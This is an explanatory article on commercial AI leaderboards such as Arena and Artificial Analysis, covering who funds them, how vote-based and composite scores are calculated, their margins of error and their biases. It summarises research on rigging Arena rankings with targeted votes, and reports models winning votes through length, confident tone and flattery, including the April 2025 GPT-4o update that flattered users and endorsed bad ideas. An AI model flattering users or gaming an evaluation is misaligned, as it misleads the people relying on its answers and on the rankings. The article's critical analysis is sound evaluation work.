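# Commercial AI leaderboards as evaluators: who pays them, how labs use them, and whether they can judge safety

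## What AI benchmarking intermediaries are and who relies on them

An AI benchmarking intermediary is an organisation that provides test results or rankings of AI models for others to use, and is neither a developer of those models nor a government body. The best known is Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Artificial Analysis, a company based in San Francisco, runs each model through a fixed set of tests and publishes the results beside the model's price and speed. Developers, also known as labs, are the companies and groups that train and release models. They quote these rankings when they launch a model, and buyers and journalists use the rankings to judge whether the new model is better than the old one.

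### Benchmarks, leaderboards and developers' own scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It may be a thousand exam questions with an answer key, or a set of real software projects in which the model must make a change the maintainers would accept. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on one benchmark or their average across several. Some leaderboards use people's votes instead of fixed tasks.

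Developers publish benchmark scores with most releases, but buyers have reason to be careful with them even if nobody has cheated. The developer chooses which benchmarks to show, which rival models to include, and how much effort its own model may spend on each question. The effort setting can change a score by more than the difference between competing products. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on its index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. Public test questions may also have been in a model's training data. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden questions, "to prevent gaming".

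Sometimes it is unclear what a developer's figure refers to. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the scores in a livestream. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison could find no written version from the company, and could not tell whether the scores belonged to Grok 4 or to Grok 4 Heavy, which came only with a subscription at ten times the price. He said the most interesting independent analysis he had seen came from Artificial Analysis, which had run the model through its own tests and given it 73 points, against 70 each for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lead was small, but Artificial Analysis had given all three models the same tests, so buyers could compare them in a way that three separate launch announcements don't allow.

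### The kinds of intermediary

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers belonged to LMSYS, a group that also drew on Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and two other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the ranking, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained that it is very hard to write a program that grades answers to the open-ended questions people ask chatbots, so they let users do the grading. Their first leaderboard, dated 3 May 2023, ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes collected in a week.

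LMSYS had a stake in its ranking from the first day because the ranking included its own model, Vicuna, which took first place. A rigged result is unlikely, since voters did not know which models had written the answers they were reading, and LMSYS published its voting data and calculations.

The basic procedure has stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes each comparison, or "battle": a visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers labelled A and B, and then picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The platform, not the visitor, chooses the two models, and their names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, Arena uses the votes to compute one score per model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates contestants' strengths from the results of pairwise contests.

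The project quickly outgrew the university. In September 2024 it moved from the group's site to its own to give it "more independence", according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 its founders turned it into a company and changed its name from Chatbot Arena to LMArena. It then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and it now keeps separate leaderboards for text, web development, images, video, search and agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Design Arena, a separate site, applies the same idea to visual work by having users vote on designs generated by models.

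Artificial Analysis publishes a composite index, a single score that averages several benchmarks using chosen weights. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, released on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office-style knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge and reasoning. Cost and speed appear next to the score, and for many buyers they matter more. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61 points, one more than its previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Few customers would switch for one point, but Neon also took about 21 minutes for an average task, down from 36 for Carbon, and cost $6.44 per task instead of $7.76. The firm also compares the companies that host models. It says it tests more than 1,000 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software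 calls hosted models. The same model can run faster, or behave differently, at one endpoint than at another.

Other organisations specialise in questions hard enough to separate the best models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers, made HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led it in October 2026 with 68%. Epoch AI, a research institute, does something similar for advanced mathematics, and Vals AI does so for professional work such as law and finance. The ARC Prize Foundation instead uses puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that AI models have tended to fail. These kinds of organisation overlap. HLE-Diamond makes up a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index, so a faulty question in HLE-Diamond also affects the index.

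OpenRouter, a gateway through which software developers send requests to models from many companies, ranks models by the traffic they receive. The investment-research firm Sacra argues in *Developer Routing Eclipses Arena Rankings* that these rankings differ from Arena's because they show which models programmers keep using after considering price, speed and reliability. The argument has some merit, since voting on Arena is free. But a model can also draw heavy traffic because it is cheap or temporarily free, and the rankings cover only OpenRouter's customers.

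Community leaderboards have mostly disappeared. Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models for anyone to download, ran a fixed set of automatic tests on such models and ranked them on its Open LLM Leaderboard until it retired the leaderboard in 2025. Sacra's *Artificial Analysis challenges Arena mindshare* describes the leaderboard's audience as people who build open models, more than buyers comparing commercial ones.

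Two sorts of evaluator fall outside this group. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but they have a public mandate and do not produce comparison tables for buyers. METR, a non-profit that studies how far models can act on their own and what harm might follow, would fit a loose reading of the definition above. However, it mainly produces measurements and reports for people concerned about risk, rather than for companies choosing a chatbot.

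### Who uses the scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) already described Arena as widely cited by leading developers when it had some 240,000 votes. In a conference presentation later that year, Chiang and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the adopters. They were describing their own platform, but the press has since reported the same thing. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as "routinely citing Arena rankings in their own launch announcements".

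An intermediary's score can be part of a launch before most people can try the model. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis put Google's new model at the top of its index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), while Google was still offering the model only to selected users. The next day, Levytam (2026) reported the ranking in the headline *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*. Readers without access could not check the claim by using the model. By 18 November, three other models had higher scores.

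Some news outlets now report which models lead the rankings and by how much. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), whose title means roughly "weekly ranking of large AI models", reported on 16 November that Gemini 4 Carbon had entered the overall list on Arena in first place with 1,526 points, four ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. The Chinese technology site cautioned that this gap was within the margin of error and that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences, not an absolute test of ability. Nine days later, 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Google held the top three places on the text leaderboard and that the lead had changed hands twice in less than two months, but that an Anthropic model was still first on a leaderboard for agents.

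Both large intermediaries invite buyers to use them for purchasing decisions. On its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis offers to help visitors "choose the best model and provider" and links to a tool that recommends one. In the spring, Arena added to its leaderboards each model's price and the amount of text it can take in at once, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026).

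In the first "AI barometer" of the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique, published on 10 November 2026, Souissi (2026) shows how an IT department might use such figures. His article, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, separates developers' own claims from what he counted as independent measurements, which came largely from Artificial Analysis and Arena. He then calculated a monthly bill for 20,000 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $200,800, at $10.04 a task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra would cost $19,200, at $0.96 a task. These costs per task match those Artificial Analysis had published for its own tests, so the saving of $181,600 holds only for a company whose work resembles those tests and whose staff would be content with the cheaper model's answers. The bill also leaves out the cost of the surrounding software.

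Souissi's title means that a single ranking is no longer enough, and his comparison of the two lists bears that out:

| Model | Rank on the Artificial Analysis index (8 November 2026) | Rank on Arena's text leaderboard (6 November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 4 | 24 |
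| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 8 | 3 |

A buyer who looked only at the first list would have shortlisted GPT-6 Astra, but one who looked only at the second would hardly have noticed it. Ranks exaggerate the gap, since five points separated 20th place from 28th on the list that IT之家 published ten days later. Even so, the choice of intermediary can determine which models a buyer considers.

It is harder to establish how often a ranking decides a purchase. Zhang, writing for the investment-research firm Contrary Research, cites a 2024 Scale AI survey in which 72% of the enterprises developing AI systems ran their own evaluations. The figure is old, and Scale AI sells evaluation services, but it fits how a careful buyer would behave, using public rankings to make a shortlist and private tests to choose from it. Willison works in a similar way on a smaller scale. In July 2026 he saw on an Artificial Analysis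 chart that a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek might be the best value available, then gave it his usual informal test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle. The first drawing disappointed him, but a higher effort setting produced a much better one. Smaller companies, with no time to run tests, probably rely more on rankings, though that is a guess.

The evidence that investors rely on leaderboards is thinner still. The Chinese finance portal 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) carried the Arena round-up of 16 November in its stock-market section, presumably because it would interest shareholders in the companies concerned. Artificial Analysis lists J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve System among the institutions that publicly refer to its work, alongside Bloomberg, the Financial Times and most of the large developers. The list indicates that the audience extends well beyond programmers, though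 it doesn't show what a bank did with the numbers.

No law or regulator appointed these organisations as evaluators. They hold that role only as long as other people treat their scores as evaluations. Their usefulness depends on their independence, which Artificial Analysis claims in the first line of its self-description.

Intermediaries need money, early access to models, or both from the developers they rank, yet they are trusted to publish judgements that can embarrass those developers. Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to customers that include developers, and this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. It also works with developers to put their unreleased models before its voters under code names. Artificial Analysis needed access controlled by Google to score Gemini 4 Carbon in October.

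That does not necessarily make the judgement wrong. Auditors and film critics work under similar pressures, with mixed records. But a reader deciding how far to rely on a ranking needs to know what the score measures, who pays for it, which version of the model the firm tested, and whether the developer could hide a bad result. The answers matter more once the same firms begin to rank models on safety, because customers are less likely to discover a mistake there just by using the product.

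## How to read a ranking made from user votes

In the week ending 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520, according to IT之家. A seven-point lead means that if 100 people compared an answer from each model, about 51 would prefer Carbon's. The points reflect expected votes, not correct answers or finished tasks.

### From one battle to a score

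Arena says that a battle counts towards the ranking only if the visitor votes before seeing the two models' names. This excludes votes from the mode in which visitors choose the models themselves.

For the basic calculation Arena needs three facts about each battle: which model was on the left, which was on the right, and which won. It then searches for the set of scores, one per model, that makes the votes it received as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and votes. If A and B are the scores of two models, then on Arena's scale

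P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Leads translate into win rates as follows:

| Lead in points | Expected win rate of the leader |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 51% |
| 45 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45 points higher than GLM 5.3, which ranked 30th that week. By the formula, voters would still prefer GLM 5.3's answer in about 44 out of 100 battles between the two.

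Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would not change them. Arena therefore has to fix the level by giving one reference model a set score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which that model was Mixtral 8x7B, with 1,114 points. Because the level is arbitrary, scores from different leaderboards can't be compared. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,769 points for web development in the same week, but that doesn't mean it is better at building websites than at conversation.

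The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. News reports often call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating. Arena used Elo at first, but later changed to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*). An Elo rating changes after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players improve or decline. A released model should stay the same, so an old vote is as informative as a new one.

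The calculation assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength. If A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 69%. Real results may differ, because A may write better code than C but worse letters. The calculation also assumes that a chain of battles connects every model to every other. If no model in one group had ever been compared with a model in another, Arena could raise all the scores in one group by the same amount and they would fit the votes just as well. A site can easily avoid this by mixing its models, but it is much harder to make sure that the battles are a fair sample of the comparisons that matter to the reader.

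Arena doesn't draw its pairs evenly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the policy of 30 April 2026, under which new and leading models may appear more often than others and every battle includes at least one publicly available model. Arena corrects for this by reweighting the votes, essentially counting a battle for less if its pairing came up too often. Without this correction, a model that mostly met opponents it beats more often than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts would score too high. If the formula described voters perfectly, uneven draws would only make some scores less precise, but it is an approximation. The company has published the code behind its leaderboards, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes, so outsiders can inspect the correction, but they can run it only on the fraction of the votes that Arena releases.

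Reweighting can balance the models but not the prompts or the voters. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these battles brought longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters in them also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation to keep it out of the models' scores. That was a sensible correction, and Arena announced it. But it doesn't undo the change in prompts, so scores from April and June measure slightly different things.

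A model's rank can also depend on which other models are in the ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recalculated scores from about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, leaving out one family of models. The order of the remaining models changed, and some moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained only part of the movement. So whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the data, for example, affected how some models from other companies ranked against one another.

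### How large a lead has to be

Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. If a new model wins about half of its first 1,000 battles, its win rate has a 95% margin of error, from chance alone, of 3.1 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000)). Near an even contest, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven points of score, so the model's score is uncertain by a little over 20 points in either direction.

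The published intervals agree with this rough calculation. In the tables for early September 2026, as printed by IT之家, one model on the coding leaderboard had 935 votes and an interval of ±20, and another had 1,118 votes and ±18. On the web-development leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a wider interval, ±24, despite having 1,199 votes. This is probably because it was 109 points ahead of the model in third place, and when a model wins most of its battles, its exact strength is harder to estimate.

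When two models' scores each have an interval of ±20, the difference between them has an interval of about ±28, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place on the November text leaderboard. A newly listed model could therefore rank anywhere in the top ten by luck. More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes four times as many. Gemini 4 Carbon had ±10 from 4,262 votes, and Meta's Muse Wonder had ±6 from 16,158.

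The two leaders in November had intervals of ±10 and ±5, so their seven-point gap was well within the margin. IT之家 treats any such gap as a tie, but if chance were the only source of error, the odds would be about eight to one that voters prefer Carbon to Argon. They would prefer it in only 51 battles out of 100, though, and few buyers would pay for a difference that small even if they were certain of it.

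Arena now publishes a "rank spread", which uses the intervals to give each model a best and a worst rank. A model's best rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Gemini 4 Neon entered the text leaderboard in third place with 1,513 points, ±9. No model's interval lay entirely above Neon's, so its best rank was first. The other nine models in the top ten all had intervals that reached above 1,504, the bottom of Neon's, so its worst rank was tenth or lower. Third was the best single estimate of Neon's rank, but a buyer should check the spread before dropping the eighth-place model from a shortlist.

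Small weekly changes deserve the same caution. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 14 points on the web-development leaderboard in a week and kept first place. The drop was smaller than the score's ±16 interval, so it was not good evidence that the model's standing had fallen.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Huang and colleagues studied the same weakness by asking how few votes they could remove to change which model ranks first, if they chose the most damaging votes. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores in full. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but the recalculation confirms every change of order it reports.

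| Votes analysed | Number of votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |

On the text data, two votes separated the first-place and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on Bradley-Terry scores. A model 400 points ahead of its opponent is expected to win ten battles out of eleven, so a win adds little information, and a loss lowers its score about ten times as much as a win raises it.

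The result is less alarming than it looks because chance is unlikely to remove exactly the two votes that change the ranking, and the two GPT-4 versions were nearly level anyway. Basketball ratings were fragile too. Still, confidence intervals don't rule out this problem, since they measure ordinary chance variation rather than the effect of a few unusual votes. The researchers found cases in which the intervals put one model alone in first place, but it lost that position when a small share of votes was removed.

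MT-bench was the most robust of the rankings that Huang and colleagues tested, which they think is because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compared only six models, with wide gaps between them, and wide gaps make a ranking harder to change no matter who the judges are.

Careless voters are a more ordinary risk. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Some votes on Arena are probably careless, since voting is free and visitors often have no stake in the answer.

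Deliberate manipulation takes more work, because an outsider can add votes but can't delete other people's. Min and colleagues tested it offline on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote on two models slightly shifts the scores of the rest. A manipulator can therefore promote a model by voting in battles that don't include it. With this approach, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In an idealised test, where the manipulator always knew which models were on the screen, 20,000 rigged votes raised the chosen models by about ten places on average. The gain was about four places when the manipulator could use only battles that included the chosen model.

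*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and four universities, estimates that it takes roughly a thousand votes to visibly change a ranking, though the number depends on where the model starts. In the paper's simulation, moving a model from 129th to 125th took 381 votes, while moving one from fifth to first took 3,127. Because most battles don't involve the target model, a manipulator would have had to go through about 206,000 battles to cast those 3,127 votes. Doing so from a few accounts would be easy to notice.

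The researchers had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with it on countermeasures. Arena already blocked bots, limited how often a visitor could act, looked for suspicious users and discarded votes when a model had revealed its name. It was adding a login and a test to tell people from programs. At the time Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, which is mildly reassuring, though a competent attempt would be hard to detect.

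None of these measures completely prevents manipulation, and some have drawbacks. People may vote differently once they have to log in. Arena could publish slightly blurred scores, which would make manipulators easier to catch but give everyone else a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went strongly against the expected result, but their best manipulation strategies still raised a model six or seven places. Such a filter would also delete honest votes for unexpected winners, which may be the first sign that a small model has become good at something.

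Fleisig and colleagues revisited the question in November 2026 with a smaller set of votes and a wider range of methods. By adding or changing up to 10,000 votes in a set of about 100,000, they moved models up by as many as 20 places. Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the main text ranking, with more than five million, is much harder to manipulate than newer rankings for coding or search. Buyers who want a model for a particular job are likely to consult those smaller rankings.

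In one experiment, the researchers raised a model from 33rd place to 18th without dishonest votes, by adding copies of real battles in a language that suited it. A large group of sincere users with similar interests could have the same effect without meaning to. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. That would help, but someone at Arena would have to choose the groups and justify, for example, counting poetry as much as programming.

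All three teams worked with past votes, not the live site. They showed that manipulation is possible and fairly cheap, but not that anyone has done it. The possibility of manipulation, like the confidence intervals, makes a difference of two or three places weak evidence for anything.

### What a vote measures

More votes make a leaderboard's scores more precise, but they make the scores more representative only if the new voters are more like the people whose opinions the reader cares about. Arena tells visitors that its leaderboard becomes more "reliable and representative" the more they vote, but its voters are self-selected. An individual's preferences can also differ considerably from the average.

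Even with a perfect sample of users, a ranking depends on what those users reward. The best evidence on how the length of answers affects votes comes from Arena's own researchers. In 2024 many people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, found that presentation was part of the reason. When the researchers controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

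Their method, style control, extends the Bradley-Terry calculation. It estimates a score for each model, along with how much an answer gains from being longer than its rival and from having more headings, bold text and lists. Each model's score then reflects how it would do against an answer of similar length and layout. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they tested.

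Style control relies on observed votes rather than an experiment, so it can't fully separate style from quality. A worked explanation makes a maths answer longer and may also make it better. If the calculation attributes the whole gain to length, it lowers a model's score for being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and planned randomised trials to address it. Until such trials have results, it is sensible to compare the rankings with and without style control, and to be wary of any model that ranks well in only one of them.

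Tone, like formatting, can please voters. Models on Arena later seemed to become more emotionally expressive, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. Arena again warned that a positive tone might accompany better answers. Each correction deals only with a habit that somebody has noticed and can count. Adjusting for extra headings, for example, does nothing about a wrong answer stated with great confidence.

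There is reason to think that a confident tone and flattery can win votes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded more assertive. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief to one that corrected it. These studies used paid raters or data collected for training, so they don't show how often this happens on Arena. But Arena's voters are volunteers with less reason to check facts than paid raters, and many ask questions because they don't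 know the answer.

Training a model on this kind of approval can lead it to flatter its users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

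OpenAI had tested the update before the release on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released the update based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

Unlike an Arena voter, a user who gives a thumbs-up in ChatGPT knows which product wrote the answer and has no second answer to compare it with. A rival answer might have exposed some of the flattery. But both a thumbs-up and an Arena vote record how a person feels about an answer just after reading it, before acting on it or finding out whether it was right. The episode is therefore good evidence that immediate approval can favor worse answers, and weaker evidence about how inaccurate Arena's ranking is.

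Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, say that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions. Their main evidence is the research on private testing and uneven sampling at Arena, but that is a different problem, because a developer could select its best private variant even if voters judged quality perfectly. The votes themselves give only mixed support for the claim. If voters responded only to length and formatting, the models would score about the same after style control, which adjusts for both. Li and colleagues still found a ranking after this adjustment, with most of the leading models above GPT-4o mini, though a confident tone or flattery could still explain part of it.

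Arena responds to such criticism by saying that its votes come from real use. People bring their own questions, in their own words and languages, and developers can't find those questions in advance and train on them as they can with a public exam. Arena argues that a good evaluation should reflect lived experience and "not just expert opinion". This argument has some merit for open-ended requests, such as a wedding speech or advice on a difficult email, where the user's preference is close to the right standard and a fixed answer key wouldn't make sense.

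*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a trade-off between resembling real use, which favors letting anyone vote, and controlling who judges, which requires selecting the voters. It mentions earlier work in which online crowd workers and schoolteachers rated generated text very differently. A company that wants a pleasant assistant for the general public can therefore take the text leaderboard fairly seriously. A company that wants a model to check contracts learns much less from it, because most voters couldn't say which of two readings of a clause is correct.

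In July 2026 Arena also introduced AutoEvals, which rank models without waiting for new votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, they use reward models, which are programs trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer users would prefer. This should be faster and cheaper, but the rankings will also reflect any bias past voters had toward long or agreeable answers, unless Arena removes it during training.

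### From votes to behaviour

Arena has started to look at what people do as well as what they prefer. In June 2026 it opened Agent Arena, its leaderboard for agents. Visitors can't easily judge a long task, such as writing a program or preparing a file, by reading two answers. Arena therefore collects signals from the sessions, including whether the user downloaded the resulting file, expressed disapproval or had to ask again, and whether the model followed corrections.

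Users send these signals while doing their own work, so a model's charm is less likely to sway them. Someone who needs a working spreadsheet will complain about a broken one however politely the model presents it. The results also differ from the vote rankings. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the agent leaderboard with a "net improvement" (IT之家's translation) of 27.4%, plus or minus 3 points, compared with 19.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it ranked seventh on the text leaderboard. The difference may come from the tasks as much as from the method, so it doesn't prove that the text voters were wrong.

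Arena also has to interpret users' behaviour. A user may download a file and discover the mistake a week later, or give up without complaining. Some of Arena's early decisions about what these signals mean were poor. Its score for steerability, or how well a model takes correction, originally checked only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model therefore had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. On 30 September Arena changed the score to cover every turn of the conversation that it could judge.

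Two weeks later, Arena found a similar fault in its measure of how models handle the command line. The score had counted the turns a model took to recover from an error, so error-free work again earned no credit. Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. It used a language model to identify failures, because the old rules had sometimes treated a correct test or an empty search as a mistake. Many models changed rank as a result.

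Arena explained both changes publicly and promised to recalculate past figures, which is how a careful evaluator should handle such errors. In November it reorganised the leaderboard again, into six indexes, and dropped its signal for tool hallucination, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Anyone comparing an agent score from the summer with one from December should first check whether both measure the same thing.

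## How to read a composite index or a speed test

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October 2026. The score is an average of nine tests that are scored in different ways, so it isn't a percentage of anything. Most of the tests count the tasks a model completed, but one converts a rating from head-to-head comparisons into a number between 0 and 100, and another partly measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. Fixed tests avoid the problem of voters who like long, confident answers, but somebody has to choose the tests, decide how much each one counts and grade the answers.

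### What goes into the index

The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November. Artificial Analysis publishes its components and weights:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks × runs | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 15% | 91 × 1 | Language models |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | 657 × 1 | Program |
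| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 × 5 | Language model |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 × 3 | Program and language model |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on the command line | 10% | 66 × 3 | Program |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | 70 × 3 | Program |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 × 5 | Program |
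| AA-Omniscience | Short factual questions | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Language model with answer key |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult exam questions | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Language model with answer key |

When Artificial Analysis runs a test several times, it averages the results. Its prompts contain instructions but no worked examples. It sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for ordinary models. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, it uses 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value.

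Some of these choices won't suit every buyer. The index is mainly in English. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with an image, and Artificial Analysis grades models on the full set even if they can't read images. This can lower a text-only model's index score by up to 2.7 points, a difference that is irrelevant to a company that will only send it text.

Language models from the companies being ranked do much of the grading. OpenAI's models grade all or part of five tests that together carry 60% of the weight. For the factual and exam questions, they only compare an answer with a key, which leaves little room for bias. AA-Briefcase requires more judgement, so Artificial Analysis uses a panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to reduce any bias towards models from a grader's own company. Meta and DeepSeek have no models on that panel. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced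 several graders in August, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same, so the choice of grader probably matters less than the choice of tests.

AA-Briefcase also shows that a test's influence on the index depends on how its results are scaled, as well as on its official weight. Artificial Analysis converts the test's Elo-style rating to a percentage with the formula (rating − 500) / 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 1,812, which becomes 66% and, at the test's 15% weight, adds 9.8 points to its index score. A lead of 100 rating points is therefore worth 0.75 of an index point. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth twice as much with no change in the official weight.

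Artificial Analysis freezes this rating when it adds a model to the index, but the rating on the test's own page can keep changing. Raschka, who publishes model profiles based on the index, warns that the average of the published parts can therefore differ from the official total. Anyone copying a score should note its date and version.

### How large a gap has to be

Artificial Analysis gives no margin of error for the total alongside its list of weights and runs, but the task counts allow a rough estimate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. On another 70 tasks of the same kind, it could easily have scored up to 12 points higher or lower, which would move the index by nearly two points. The same calculation for the other tests, leaving out AA-Briefcase, gives a combined margin of about three points in either direction.

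That margin is probably too wide for comparing two models, because both take the same tasks and an unusually easy set helps both. Still, the one-point lead Opus 5.5 had over GPT-6 Astra in October was no reason to prefer Opus 5.5, whereas its eight-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon was probably real.

Simply rerunning the tests produces much smaller differences. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which Artificial Analysis introduced its factual test, reports a standard deviation below 0.005 across ten runs on a sample of models. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, because a single changed answer would move the score by more than 0.005 on the published scale, which runs from −100 to 100. The standard deviation was therefore less than half a published point. This is good evidence that the models answer consistently, but it doesn't show that the questions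 are a fair sample of what a buyer would ask.

### How a new version changes the order

Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, counting small corrections. Version 4.0, in January, dropped a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU-Pro), a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench). AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. Version 4.0 replaced them with AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations.

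The new tests reversed the order of two leading models. The scores for version 3.0 come from the news site Aigazine, and those for version 4.0 from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

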